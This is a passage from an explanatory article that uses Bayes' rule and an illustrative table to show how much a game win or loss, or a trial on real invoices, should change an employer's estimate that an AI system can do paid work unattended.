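It is too early to see much effect on businesses. McKinsey's August survey came before Astra's release in September. Even if profits rise in 2027, it would be hard to tell why, because models will have improved in many other ways by then.

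A forecast would be more informative than looking back at the dates. Researchers could test the next 30 models on a new game and publish a prediction of how they would rank on an office test that nobody had run yet. They could make a second prediction from general benchmark scores alone. If the game results improved the predictions, employers would have a reason to pay attention to games.

### How much should one result change a forecast?

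Until someone runs such a study, an employer has to estimate how strong the evidence from a game is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can work unattended, meaning it can finish a certain kind of paid work to an acceptable standard with little or no correction. The company then learns that the system has won a game. The numbers here are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 100 systems like this one, 20 can work unattended and 80 can't. The game is famous and the harness helps a lot, so a system that can work unattended would win 90% of the time, and one that can't would still win 60% of the time. Then 18 of the 20 capable systems would win, and so would 48 of the other 80. A winner therefore has an 18 in 66 chance of being capable, or 27%, which is only seven points above the company's estimate before the win.

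The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

new probability = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability, before the result, that the system can work unattended, a is the chance of the result if the system can, and b is the chance of the result if it can't.

| Result | a | b | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at a familiar game with a helpful harness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
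| Win at an unfamiliar game with a minimal harness | 0.9 | 0.2 | 53% |
| Failure at the familiar game, despite the helpful harness | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| Failure that poor vision may explain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 14% |

Winning the unfamiliar game is much better evidence because a system that can't work unattended would rarely win it. The capable systems win equally often in the first two rows, so the difference between 27% and 53% comes entirely from how many of the other systems win.

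How much a loss should lower the estimate also depends on the game. Losing an easy, familiar game should lower it a lot, because nearly every capable system would have won. But a system that could do the company's paperwork perfectly well might lose a game with confusing graphics half the time, so losing that game lowers the estimate only from 20% to 14%.

Someone could reasonably dispute every number in the table. A person who believes in Epoch's deep world would make b small for an unfamiliar game, since winning it would take the same general ability as doing the job. Someone who suspects the developer trained the model on thousands of similar games would make b larger. If b were 0.6 for the unfamiliar game too, the win would again give only 27%.

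The company also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it made its 20% estimate after seeing that the model was new and did well on general benchmarks, it should already have expected a fairly good game result. If a second game is very similar to the first, winning both is hardly better evidence than winning one. Treating two wins at the unfamiliar game as independent would raise the estimate to 84%, which would be far too high if both wins came from the same training.

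The company could learn more from a trial on the actual work than from either game. Suppose it gives the system old invoices that its staff have already matched, and a capable system would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 5%. Passing would raise the estimate from 20% to 82%. Learning that the system had also won the familiar game would then raise it to 87% at most, assuming the two results were independent.
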